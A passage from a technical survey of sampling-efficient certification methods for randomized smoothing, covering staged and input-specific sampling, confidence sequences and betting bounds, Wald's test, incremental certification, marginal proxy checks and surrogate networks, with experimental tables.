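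An ensemble of ten networks needs ten forward passes for every noisy copy. To reduce this number, consensus aggregation runs the networks in order of their accuracy on held-out noisy images. If the first K agree on a class, it averages only their scores and skips the rest. Otherwise, it runs the full ensemble. The rule treats each noisy copy separately, so the ensemble with this shortcut is another base classifier, and the usual certificate applies to it.

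With K = 5, the first five of ten networks agreed on 74 per cent of the copies, which cut certification time by a factor of 1.6 and left the average radius at 0.583. With K = 2, the factor was 3.25, but the average radius fell to 0.576, compared with 0.546 for a single network.

Consensus saves the most time in cases where staged sampling saves the least. At a radius of 3σ, most copies belong to images with nearly unanimous votes, so the networks usually agree. The two methods together made certifying the ensemble ten times faster at that radius, which is about as fast as CERTIFY is for a single network. Certified accuracy was 52.0 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for the single network. However, staged sampling also makes the single network about five times faster, so the ensemble still takes more time to achieve its higher accuracy.

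### Choosing n from a pilot sample

CERTIFYADP returns only a yes or an abstention at one radius. For users who want the radius itself, *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses a separate n for each image. The method starts from the radius that a large sample, usually 100,000 copies, would certify, and the user sets how much of that radius may be lost, say 0.05.

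Before certifying any images, the program builds a lookup table over a grid of possible values of p_A. For each value, it finds the smallest n that keeps the loss within the tolerance if the top class gets exactly its expected share of the votes. Building the table takes less than a second. For each image, the program then draws a pilot sample of 1,000 copies, computes a two-sided confidence interval for p_A, looks up n at both ends of the interval, and uses the larger value.

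Suppose 900 of the 1,000 pilot votes go to "cat", with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The interval runs from 0.865 to 0.929, and the upper end requires about 2,400 copies. If the certified radius estimated from the pilot is below 0.05 even for 100,000 copies, the table gives n = 0, because losing the whole radius is within the tolerance.

Chen and colleagues compared this with giving every image the same n, chosen to match the average. The table shows their results for a tolerance of 0.05, with 500 images per test set and one RTX 2080 Ti.

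| Test set | σ | Average copies | Minutes | Average radius, n per image | Average radius, same n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 32,992 | 317 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 25,987 | 250 | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 22,237 | 39 | 0.492 | 0.483 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 21,836 | 38 | 0.647 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 21,153 | 37 | 0.780 | 0.763 |

Using 100,000 copies of every image took 962 minutes on ImageNet and would have taken almost three hours on CIFAR-10. Raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 cut the ImageNet time at σ = 1 from 250 to 185 minutes and lowered the average radius from 0.958 to 0.943.

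The higher averages come from images with p_A close to 1, which get most of the copies. On ImageNet at σ = 1, the method certified 13.4 per cent of images correctly at radius 3.5, while a fixed 26,000 copies per image certified none, because that number caps the radius at 3.46. At radius 1.0 the fixed n did slightly better, with 32.6 per cent compared with 31.8, so a user who cares about small radii would gain nothing from the method. The average certified radius can rise even when fewer images are certified at small radii, which is one of Sun and colleagues' objections to the metric.

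The tolerance can also be a percentage of the radius, which protects images with small radii but saves fewer copies. At a tolerance of 1 per cent on ImageNet, the average image still needed about 70,000 copies. In 2026, Park and colleagues ran a similar pilot-based rule on CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10,000 copies and a strict tolerance of 0.01. It used 5,883 copies on average, about 40 per cent below the maximum.

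### A guaranteed certificate and an estimated loss

The certificate can keep its full guarantee because the final radius comes from a Clopper–Pearson bound at level α. If the final batch reuses no pilot samples, the pilot fixes both the class and n before the counting starts, so the proof for CERTIFY still applies. A poor pilot then only wastes samples or reduces the certified radius.

However, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues published adds the pilot votes to the final count instead of using a fresh batch, and picks the top class again from the combined votes. Because the pilot votes helped to determine n, the total is no longer binomial and the proof fails. In the example with 2,400 copies, the pilot would supply about 40 per cent of the votes. Drawing the whole final batch afresh fixes the problem and requires at most 1,000 extra copies per image.

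The limit on the lost radius is only an estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that their n keeps the loss within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − α, but they define the loss for a vote share exactly equal to p_A, and real vote shares vary. At p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a batch of 2,000 gives a radius with a standard deviation of about 0.018, so an unlucky batch can easily lose more than 0.05. Voráček calls the control heuristic for this reason. Chen and colleagues also measure the loss from the radius at 100,000 copies, so the tolerance does not limit how much radius an image loses to the radius cap.

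### Limits fixed in advance

Both methods improved on a fixed n, but they are now mainly of historical interest. In Voráček's experiments, his sequential tests needed fewer copies than the staged scheme, largely because they set less in advance.

The batch sizes in a staged scheme need to suit the radius. For a single noise-trained network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3σ, Horváth and colleagues report a 6.1-fold saving with stages of 1,000, 10,000 and 116,000 copies, but only 2.2-fold with 100, 1,000 and 116,000. In the second schedule, only the last stage is large enough to certify anything. Even with well-chosen stages, an image can narrowly miss a decision. In the four-stage example at radius σ, an image with p_A = 0.88 falls short of the 881 votes required in the second stage about half the time. It then needs another 10,000 copies, although a single batch of about 2,000 would usually have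 been enough. The procedure also discards the votes from earlier stages.

The division of α is just as rigid. An image certified in the first stage uses only a quarter of α, and the rest is wasted. An image that reaches the fourth stage also gets only a quarter, because the earlier stages have used the rest. This is true even at a radius of 3σ, where the first two stages cannot certify anything. If the image gets 101,401 votes in the fourth stage at radius σ, one too few, the procedure abstains after more than 131,000 runs, and no α is left for another batch. Input-specific sampling has the same problem after a single test. It uses all of α on the n chosen from the pilot, so if the resulting radius is slightly smaller than the user needs, drawing more copies and computing a new bound would break the guarantee.

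## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

Staged and input-specific sampling both fix in advance when to look at the votes. It would be simpler to draw noisy copies in a stream, check the votes as they come in, and stop once the result is clear. A confidence sequence allows this, unlike ordinary confidence bounds, and Voráček builds two such sequences for smoothing.

### Why nobody can watch an ordinary bound

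A Clopper–Pearson bound is too high with probability at most α if the user computes it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Each time the user recomputes the bound as the sample grows, there is another chance that it will be too high.

Suppose a class has a true probability of exactly one half, α is 0.05, and the user recomputes the lower bound after every vote, stopping as soon as it exceeds one half. Five votes out of five are enough to stop, and this happens 3.1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the user can stop at seven out of eight, then at nine out of 11, and so on. The chance of a false result reaches 5.1 per cent by the eighth vote and 9.9 per cent by the twentieth, almost double the stated rate. At α = 0.001, a user who checks after every vote from the 100th to the 100,000th would wrongly certify this class about 3 per cent of the time, which is about 30 times the stated rate.

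With unlimited samples, the failure becomes certain. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that a running average will infinitely often leave any band around the true mean whose width shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of samples so far. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in most earlier work in their field, which estimates the behaviour of random systems from simulations, and compared it to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right".

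The mistake also occurs in smoothing. Park and colleagues tested a baseline that checks the votes after every 1,000 copies, up to 10,000, and stops when more samples seem unlikely to raise the radius by more than 1 per cent. It used 7,281 copies per CIFAR-10 image on average. It computes the final radius from an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at the sample size where it stopped, so the usual guarantee does not cover that radius. The effect on the error rate may be small, because the rule does not wait for a large radius, but nobody has proved a limit on it.

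### Intervals that all hold together

A confidence sequence gives an interval I_t after every sample t, such that

P(p lies in I_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

Here a single failure probability covers the entire stream, whereas an ordinary interval's guarantee covers only one t at a time. The current interval therefore remains valid whenever the user stops, and for whatever reason. If the result is unclear, the user can draw more samples without using any more of α. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals simultaneously, the user can also keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound seen so far.

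To test a radius r, the user chooses the class with a selection sample, as in CERTIFY, and then keeps sampling until the confidence interval for that class's probability lies entirely above or below p₀ = Φ(r/σ).

### Looking only when the sample has doubled

Voráček's first construction computes ordinary bounds at a few sample sizes and divides α among them. It computes the k-th pair of bounds at 2^(k−1) samples (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and allows the lower bound a failure probability of α/(k(k+1)). As in staged sampling, the upper bounds have a separate failure allowance, here divided on the same schedule. Between these sample sizes, the most recent interval still applies.

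The shares are α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20 and so on. They add up to α because

1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1)

so in the sum each term cancels part of the next, and the first K looks together use α(1 − 1/(K+1)). However many looks follow, the total never exceeds α.

The width of a confidence interval at failure probability α is roughly proportional to √(ln(1/α)/t). Replacing α with α/(k(k+1)) changes the logarithm to ln(1/α) + ln(k(k+1)). After t samples, k is about log₂ t, so the added term grows like 2 ln(log₂ t), which is the "log log t" of the theory. At 65,536 samples, the 17th look, the added term is 5.7, compared with 6.9 for ln(1/α) at α = 0.001. At a billion samples, the added term is still 6.9. Looking after every sample, using α/(t(t+1)) each time, would add 22 at 65,536 samples and more than 41 at a billion.

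Waiting for the sample to double makes the interval at most about √2 times wider than a freshly computed one, which does not change the growth rate. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can avoid the log log term.

Exactly doubling the sample between looks wastes much of α at the start. With ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds and α = 0.001, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a majority before the fifth look, at 16 samples, and the first four looks have by then used 80 per cent of α. In the experiments, Voráček therefore enlarged the sample by a factor of only 1.1 between looks and gave the k-th look 5α/((k+4)(k+5)). These shares also add up to α, but the first is α/6 instead of α/2. The experiments used randomized Clopper–Pearson bounds.

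### Betting against each candidate probability

The second construction takes the betting bounds for averaged scores and adapts them to votes. For every candidate probability p of a "cat" vote, the gambler again starts with 1 unit of money. A correct bet on "cat" returns 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet on "not cat" returns 1/(1 − p) times the stake. These odds are fair if p is the true probability.

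Before each vote, the gambler puts a share q̂ of the money on "cat" and the rest on "not cat". A vote for "cat" then multiplies the money by q̂/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). If p is true, the expected factor is

p × q̂/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) = 1

so no choice of q̂ makes money on average. As before, the method rejects p for good once the wealth reaches 1/α, and the confidence interval consists of the values that remain.

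Ville's inequality makes this valid at every moment. If wealth starts at 1, never goes negative and has no tendency to grow, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. A gambler who stops on reaching 1/α is still playing a fair game, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than a fraction α of gamblers stopped with 1/α, the average would exceed 1. The probability that the true p is never ruled out is therefore at least 1 − α. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) builds its confidence sequence from the factor used for averaged scores, 1 + λ(X − p). For votes, setting λ = (q̂ − p)/(p(1 − p)) gives Voráček's factor.

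The best q̂ would be the true probability, which nobody knows. Voráček estimates it from the earlier votes as

q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1)

where H is the number of "cat" votes among the first t. The plain share H/t would be 1 after an opening vote for "cat", and a gambler who stakes everything on "cat" goes bankrupt at the first vote for anything else. The added half prevents this.

After t votes, the wealth in the game for p is

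W_t(p) = (product of the shares staked on the actual outcomes) / (p^H (1 − p)^(t − H))

Only the denominator depends on p, so a computer can play the game once and evaluate the wealth for every candidate p. The logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of p with its minimum at the observed share H/t. The values of p with wealth below 1/α therefore form an interval around H/t, and the computer can find each endpoint by binary search. When the radius is fixed, this search is unnecessary. The wealth does not depend on the order of the votes, so a program can calculate beforehand how many votes are needed at each t and then only compare counts.

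### Six votes by hand

Suppose α = 0.05, so that a candidate drops out when the wealth reaches 20, and the votes are cat, cat, cat, fox, cat, cat. The table shows three candidates.

| Vote | Share staked on "cat" | Wealth for p = 0.2 | Wealth for p = 0.5 | Wealth for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cat | 0.500 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 2: cat | 0.750 | 9.4 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 3: cat | 0.833 | 39.1 | 2.5 | 0.43 |
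| 4: fox | 0.875 | 6.1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 5: cat | 0.700 | 21.4 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 6: cat | 0.750 | 80.1 | 1.3 | 0.35 |

The third vote eliminates 0.2. The fox vote then lowers the wealth for 0.2 to 6.1, but 0.2 remains eliminated because Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth reached at any point.

After three votes, the staked shares multiply to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.833 = 0.3125. The lower endpoint solves 0.3125/p³ = 20, which gives p = 0.25, and the upper endpoint is 1. After six votes, the interval runs from 0.269 to 0.999 and still contains 0.5, so nothing is certified. Seven "cat" votes in a row would have ruled out 0.5, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound with a sample size fixed beforehand would have needed five.

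### Measured savings

Voráček tested both constructions on CIFAR-10 with a 40-layer network, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The task was to decide whether each image is certifiable at a given radius. The table gives the average number of noisy copies and average time per image.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sampling | 1,976 (0.13 s) | 3,593 (0.23 s) | 4,623 (0.30 s) |
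| Union bound | 635 (0.05 s) | 2,557 (0.19 s) | 2,670 (0.21 s) |
| Betting | 531 (0.05 s) | 2,169 (0.17 s) | 2,130 (0.17 s) |

Betting needed 1.7 to 3.7 times fewer copies than staged sampling, and about 50 to 190 times fewer than a fixed 100,000. Running time fell by less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. A GPU works in batches, so stopping after a few votes saves little time unless other work fills the batch. Voráček's program filled it with copies of other undecided images, which is possible when certifying a test set but not when a query arrives alone.

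The results vary a lot between networks. After retraining the same network with the same settings, betting needed 2,206, 1,665 and 3,932 copies at the three radii, and staged sampling needed 4,150, 2,266 and 4,760. Staged sampling therefore needed 1.2 to 1.9 times as many copies as betting, a smaller gap than for the first network. At radius 0.5, betting used four times as many copies as it had for the first network. Tests with a different noise and a different measure of perturbation size gave similar savings, from 1.2 to 3.1 times. In one of them, betting used 15 per cent fewer copies than staged sampling but took just as long. Betting consistently needed fewer samples across the twelve comparisons, and the 3.7-fold saving was the largest.

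Voráček also ran the methods until the two-sided 99.9 per cent confidence interval for the class probability was narrower than a given width, and averaged the results over 500 images. The last column below adds a simple alternative, the fixed sample size n at which a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough for any vote count.

| Width | Union bound | Betting | Staged sampling | Fixed n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
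| 0.03 | 21,513 | 20,918 | 81,080 | 12,100 |
| 0.02 | 49,198 | 47,215 | 94,900 | 27,200 |
| 0.01 | 197,628 | 199,771 | 768,560 | 108,500 |

Confidence sequences need far fewer samples than staged sampling here, but fixing n in advance needs the fewest and is the best choice for this task. The required interval width does not depend on the image, so the votes give little information about when to stop, and keeping the interval valid at every moment takes more samples than early stopping saves.

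### Wald's test and the images near the threshold

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in the 1940s, needs the fewest samples on average of any test with the same error rates. It compares two known probabilities, here the threshold p₀ and the true p_A, and stops once the votes are sufficiently more likely under one than under the other. Nobody can run it on an image, because p_A is unknown, but Voráček uses it as the ideal. A gambler who knew p_A and staked exactly that share of their wealth on "cat" would be running Wald's test, because their wealth would equal the ratio of the two likelihoods.

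Because the gambler has to estimate p_A, its wealth is smaller than under the best constant share chosen in hindsight, by a factor of about 40 after 1,000 votes and 400 after 100,000. This factor grows as roughly √(πt/2), which is why the proved width of the betting sequence has a log t term instead of log log t. The difference hardly matters at ordinary sample sizes. At 65,536 samples, betting adds 5.8 to ln(1/α) and the doubling scheme adds 5.7. The doubling scheme's union bound adds clearly less than betting only at very large sample sizes.

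The next table shows approximate average sample sizes for deciding about a radius of σ, where the threshold is 0.841, with both error rates at 0.001.

| True p_A | Wald's test | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 52 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 680 |
| 0.85 | 24,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.845 | 137,000 | 255,000 |

Most images are easy, and betting needs few extra samples on them. Near the threshold, the number of samples grows rapidly even for Wald's test. Halving the margin between p_A and the threshold cuts the average gain in evidence per vote to a quarter, so the test needs four times as many votes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves that every sequential test of a yes-or-no probability needs an expected number of samples at least of order ln(1/δ)/margin², where δ is the error rate. A better test can therefore lower the constant factor, but images near the threshold will still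 need many samples.

This also makes the average sample size sensitive to a few images. If the values of p_A are spread evenly around the threshold, half as many images lie within half the distance, but each needs four times as many samples, so the closest few dominate the total. Without a maximum sample size, the average would keep growing as the test set grew. A few such images could explain most of the fourfold difference between the original and the retrained network.

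In practice, then, the operator needs a maximum number of samples and abstains on any image still undecided at that point. The operator can later resume the same stream and keep every earlier vote, whereas an abstention at the end of staged sampling is final.

### What early stopping cannot do

These savings depend on fixing the radius in advance. If the user instead wants the largest radius that the votes can support, sampling has no natural stopping point, because each additional vote for a unanimous class slightly raises the lower bound L. The user may stop at any time and report σΦ⁻¹(L) for the current L, but stopping earlier gives a smaller radius.

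Early stopping also does not raise the radius cap. After n unanimous votes, no valid rule without added randomness can give a lower bound on p_A above α^(1/n), and betting gives a somewhat lower bound because it must also remain valid when checked at other sample counts. With 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, betting certifies 3.65σ, compared with 3.81σ for a single Clopper–Pearson bound. Certifying 3σ takes at least 5,114 votes with a fixed n and about 8,900 with betting. Early stopping still saves samples at large radii when most images fail certification. For example, an image with p_A = 0.9 cannot be certified at 3σ, and betting establishes this after about 25 votes.

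Voráček suggests that a confidence sequence can also solve Chen and colleagues' problem of limiting the lost radius, with a real guarantee, by sampling until the interval is short enough. This works when the interval's width is measured in probability. When it is measured in radius, sampling never stops on images whose noisy samples all get the same class, because the upper bound on p_A stays at 1 and the upper bound on the radius stays infinite. Capping the radius at a maximum value of interest would solve this.

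When the user fixes n in advance, Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for votes, because a confidence sequence reserves part of α for interim looks that nobody takes. For averaged scores, *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) adapts betting to a fixed n. The gambler sets each stake according to how many rounds are left and how much the money still has to grow, bets aggressively when behind near the end, and stops on reaching the target. Voráček and Orabona prove that changing Hoeffding's method in this way never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it. The full algorithm's width approaches the theoretical optimum as n grows.

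### Confidence sequences outside smoothing

Much recent work applies the same statistics to other repeated runs of a model. Kueffner and colleagues replaced invalid or overly cautious intervals with confidence sequences and needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method. Part of that gain came from a new test and a different way of combining sampling with computation.

A common technique with language models is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer, which poses a problem close to PREDICT's. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to certify that an answer named in advance is the most frequent one. The certificate is valid under any stopping rule and does not require knowing what other answers are possible. The rate for the stopping time does not depend on the number of possible answers. Applied to smoothing, such a test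 could let PREDICT stop early even when no class has a majority.

Early stopping does not help if the bounds are too loose. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a valid rule for the same problem from Hoeffding's inequality by dividing the error probability among all sample sizes. At an error rate of 5 per cent, this rule needs at least 53 identical answers to stop, but the experiments allow only 20 answers. The experiments instead use a rule that can stop after nine answers but, as the paper acknowledges, is not valid when the results are checked repeatedly. A betting-based test would need only seven matching answers to establish a majority for an answer named in advance.

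*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's error rate is below a fixed limit, which is the same yes-or-no decision as certifying one radius. It stops when the interval

observed rate ± √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n))

lies entirely on one side of the limit. This has the right log log form, but the constant is too small. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error allowances at 1, 2, 4 and 8 samples are δ, δ/2, δ/3 and δ/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit. For a true rate of one half, the observed rate is in fact certain to leave the band eventually. Replacing log₂(2n) by k(k+1), with looks only at the doublings as in Voráček's schedule, would restore the guarantee at a small cost in width.

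## Reusing, approximating or predicting the samples

Early stopping reduces the number of noisy copies, but it still samples each input from scratch. A user who already has votes for a similar model, or for thousands of other inputs, might need far fewer copies. The strength of the remaining guarantee depends on what replaces the missing votes.

### Certifying a modified model from the original's votes

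Developers often change a network after certifying it, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization) so that it runs faster. The old certificates do not cover the new network, even if it almost always gives the same answers. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) reuses the original network's results by bounding how often the two networks disagree under the same noise.

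Let ζ be the probability that f and f′ return different classes for the same noisy copy. Whenever f returns "cat" and the two agree, f′ returns "cat" as well, so

P(f′(x + ε) = "cat") ≥ p_A − ζ

The user needs a lower bound L on p_A, which the original votes supply, and an upper bound U on ζ. If L fails with probability at most α₁ and U with probability at most α₂, then L − U is a lower bound on p_A for f′ that fails with probability at most α₁ + α₂. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(L − U). Both bounds can use the same noise, provided f′ was not tuned on it.

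The method saves samples because ζ is small, and bounding a small probability takes few samples. Suppose f returned "cat" for 90,000 of 100,000 copies, σ is 0.5, and α₁ and α₂ are both 0.0005. The user runs f′ on 5,000 of the same copies and finds five disagreements. Then L is 0.8968, U is 0.0035, and the radius is 0.622. Certifying f′ from scratch with 5,000 copies would give a radius of about 0.603, and reaching 0.622 would take about 20,000 copies. The method therefore needs about a quarter as many samples, provided that the user has stored f's answer for each copy and can regenerate the noise. Otherwise the user has to run f again too.

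When votes are nearly unanimous, reusing them certifies a smaller radius than starting again. If f returned "cat" every time and f′ never disagrees in 5,000 noisy copies, the combined bound certifies a radius of 1.47, whereas 5,000 fresh votes from f′ would certify 1.50. The user can use the original votes to choose between the two methods before running f′, without weakening the guarantee. Several modified versions can also share the same L, so the total error probability for ten of them is at most α₁ + 10α₂ instead of 10(α₁ + α₂).

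### A guarantee on average over inputs

Incremental certification still bounds the probability of error for each input separately, while a marginal guarantee bounds only its average over inputs drawn from some distribution.

Suppose a system certifies 10,000 photographs, 9,800 taken by day and 200 at night, and 100 of the certificates are false. This satisfies a marginal guarantee that 99 per cent of certificates are correct. But all 100 errors could be on night photographs, which would make half of the night certificates false. With ordinary smoothing, the limit α applies to each photograph, including those taken at night.

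Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a marginal guarantee in return for a much cheaper test. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate at one fixed radius r with a proxy, which checks whether the network gives the predicted class a high enough score on a single noisy copy. It works as follows:

1. Collect M clean, unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs, and certify each with ordinary smoothing at radius r.
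2. Add one draw of noise to each image and record the score that the network gives to the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest threshold λ that few of the uncertified images exceed.
4. For a new image, take the label from a majority vote over 50 noisy copies. Approve it if its score on one further copy exceeds λ.

The user sets a tolerance τ, usually 5 per cent, for the share of all inputs that the proxy approves although a perturbation has changed their label. Step 3 has to aim lower, because an attacker can also raise the chance of approval. A perturbation of length r can raise a probability β under noise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). This function is concave, so the average of the raised probabilities is at most the raised average. It is therefore enough to keep the average on clean images at or below

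τ′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ)

and the condition on λ is

(1 + number of uncertified images with scores above λ)/(M + 1) ≤ τ′

At r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, τ′ is 1.6 per cent, so with 400 calibration images, at most five uncertified images may score above λ. At r = 0.75, τ′ falls to 0.083 per cent, and the condition cannot be met with fewer than about 1,200 calibration images.

### How well the proxy does

The table gives results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5. The last column is the share of all images that passed the proxy check but did not pass full certification. The proxy's result for these images is unsupported, though not necessarily wrong.

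| Radius | Certified accuracy, smoothing (2,000 passes) | Certified accuracy, proxy (51 passes) | Unsupported approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 56.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | none |

The proxy needs 39 times fewer passes, and almost all the passes it still needs are for the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues also report a 1,950-fold saving, but that figure excludes the passes for the label.

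The comparison with 2,000 copies makes the proxy look better than it is, because a decision about one small radius needs far fewer. At radius 0.5, 95 votes out of 100 are enough for an ordinary certificate at α = 0.001. In Cohen and colleagues' results for this type of network, 37 per cent of images are correctly classified with a radius of at least 1.0, which requires a p_A of at least 0.977. Such an image gets 95 votes at least 97 per cent of the time. Ordinary smoothing with 50 selection and 100 estimation copies should therefore reach a certified accuracy of about 36 per cent at radius 0.5. That is more than the proxy's 28 per cent and comes with a guarantee for each image, though it takes three times as many passes. Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that smoothing needs too many copies to be acceptable, but this seems too pessimistic at small radii.

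The proxy can also act as a filter, with the full certificate run only on images that the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14 this takes 829 passes per image on average, while smoothing alone takes 2.4 times as many. At radius 0.5 it takes 1,512. The combination approves 72.4 per cent of images at radius 0.14, compared with 70.1 per cent for smoothing, but it loses the certificate's guarantee because the extra 2.3 points are images that the proxy approves and the full certificate does not.

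More computation in advance can make the proxy less conservative. One variant draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to bound the effect of a perturbation for each image separately rather than through the average. With a denoiser and a vision transformer as the base classifier, this raised the share of approved images at radius 0.5 from 37.5 to 49.8 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for smoothing. At radius 0.75, it approved 38.9 per cent, while the standard proxy approved none. Another variant needs only one pass because it takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy. Its label is therefore random, and the guarantee no longer applies to the output of a fixed classifier.

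The proof assumes that the label cannot change within the radius of a certified image. This is true of g but not of a majority vote over 50 copies, and the gap matters near the edge of the radius. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.7, an image qualifies for a radius of 0.25, but the worst perturbation of that length lowers p_A to 0.51. If all the other votes go to a single rival class, a vote over 50 copies then returns the wrong class about 44 per cent of the time. Requiring a statistically significant lead, as PREDICT does, would largely remove this problem but cause more abstentions.

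### When the attacker chooses the inputs

The main argument for a marginal guarantee is that it saves computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that most inputs to a real system are not attacks, and that unlabelled examples of them are usually easy to collect. They suggest using the proxy to audit large datasets, monitor robustness, handle busy content pipelines, and decide which inputs need the full certificate. A system with no time for hundreds of passes may otherwise have no certificate. When they attacked CIFAR-10 images with perturbations designed to fool smoothed classifiers, false approvals stayed below 1 per cent at every radius above zero, within the tolerance of 5 per cent.

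The proxy's guarantee covers any perturbation of a clean image, but it assumes that the clean image is a typical draw from the source. An attacker who can choose which image to perturb will pick one that the proxy handles badly.

Such images are easy to find. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6 per cent of all approvals were unsupported, but the share was 12 per cent for cats and deer and under 4 per cent for ships. The errors also cluster just above the threshold. Unsupported approvals made up 10 to 11 per cent of images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1 per cent of the highest-scoring tenth of images. A separate threshold for each class would even out the differences between classes, but it needs enough calibration images in every class, and an attacker could still look for weak spots within a class.

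The tolerance τ also applies to the average over possible calibration sets, while a user normally calibrates once. With 500 calibration images at radius zero, the share of unsupported approvals averaged 5.0 per cent over 500 random calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so roughly half of the calibrations must have exceeded the 5 per cent tolerance. Because τ is a share of all inputs, not of approvals, a proxy that approves only a fifth of its inputs could be wrong on a quarter of those approvals and still meet the tolerance.

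A marginal guarantee therefore suits settings where the attacker cannot influence the original input, such as random tampering with a stream of images from fixed cameras. It is a poor fit for spam or malware, where the attacker also writes the original.

### Prediction sets from a single noisy copy

ProxC adapts an idea from conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of classes, such as "cat or fox", instead of a single class. The sets are guaranteed to contain the true class for, say, 90 per cent of inputs on average. These methods use labelled calibration images to decide how high a class must score to enter the set. Robust versions extend the guarantee to perturbed inputs by smoothing the scores, which again requires noisy copies.

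Two papers from 2025 reduce the number of samples needed for robust conformal prediction. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, introduces BinCP, which compares each score with a threshold and keeps only the binary result. The bounds for vote counts then apply, and a small sample is enough. *One Sample Is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, uses one noisy copy per input.

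The single copy is enough for the same reason as in the proxy. The user adds noise once to every calibration image and once to each new input, so all of them remain comparable, and then calibrates to a stricter target. To miss the true class at most 10 per cent of the time under perturbations of length 0.25, with σ = 0.5, the target on clean images is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.10) − 0.5) = 0.037

With 1,000 calibration images, the sets may leave out the true class for at most 36 of them. The method doesn't estimate p_A for any input, so there is no confidence bound to tighten with more samples.

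The stricter target makes the sets larger, and a set of six classes may be of little use even if it contains the true class. The guarantee also differs from a certified radius because an attacker can still change which wrong classes appear in the set, or push the true class out of it for particular inputs, as long as average coverage stays at the guaranteed level.

### A network that predicts the vote shares

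Park and colleagues want to keep the certified radius but predict p_A instead of measuring it. Their method, RRISE, trains a surrogate network to predict from a clean image the share of votes each class would get under noise. The surrogate starts as a copy of f, and RRISE retrains only its last part, using vote shares from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image.

A prediction can be too high, so RRISE subtracts a fixed offset d from it. To find d, the user takes M held-out images and, for each, does the following:

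1. Record the surrogate's top class and its predicted probability q.
2. Run f on noisy copies of the image and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound L for that class.
3. Record the excess q − L.

The offset d is an upper quantile of these excesses. To allow a share γ of inputs to exceed it, the user sorts the excesses in increasing order and takes the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. For a new image from the same source, q − d is then at most p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of the Clopper–Pearson bounds. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − d), which takes a single pass to compute. If q − d exceeds one half and the bound holds, the surrogate's class has a majority under noise and is therefore g's answer, so checking that the two agree requires no sampling.

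Certified accuracy at radius zero was close to that of sampling with 10,000 copies. It was 70.3 per cent compared with 70.9 on CIFAR-10, 33.9 compared with 34.8 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 27.4 compared with 28.0 on Tiny ImageNet.

The training targets may not need so many samples. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.4 per cent with 500 noisy copies per training image instead of 10,000. Compared with sampling 10,000 copies per query, using 500 per training image would reduce the number of queries needed to offset the sampling done in preparation from about 50,000 to a few thousand. Against methods that sample adaptively, Park and colleagues report later break-even points, at about 211,000 and 181,000 queries, but their formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000.

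These results have a total failure probability of 0.25, so the surrogate's bound may be too high for a quarter of the inputs. The sampling methods in the comparison have the same α, but their errors differ in size from the surrogate's. With 10,000 votes and a p_A of 0.6, a Clopper–Pearson bound at that level is too high by more than 0.01 in less than 1 per cent of runs. Nothing limits the size of the surrogate's error on the inputs where its bound is too high.

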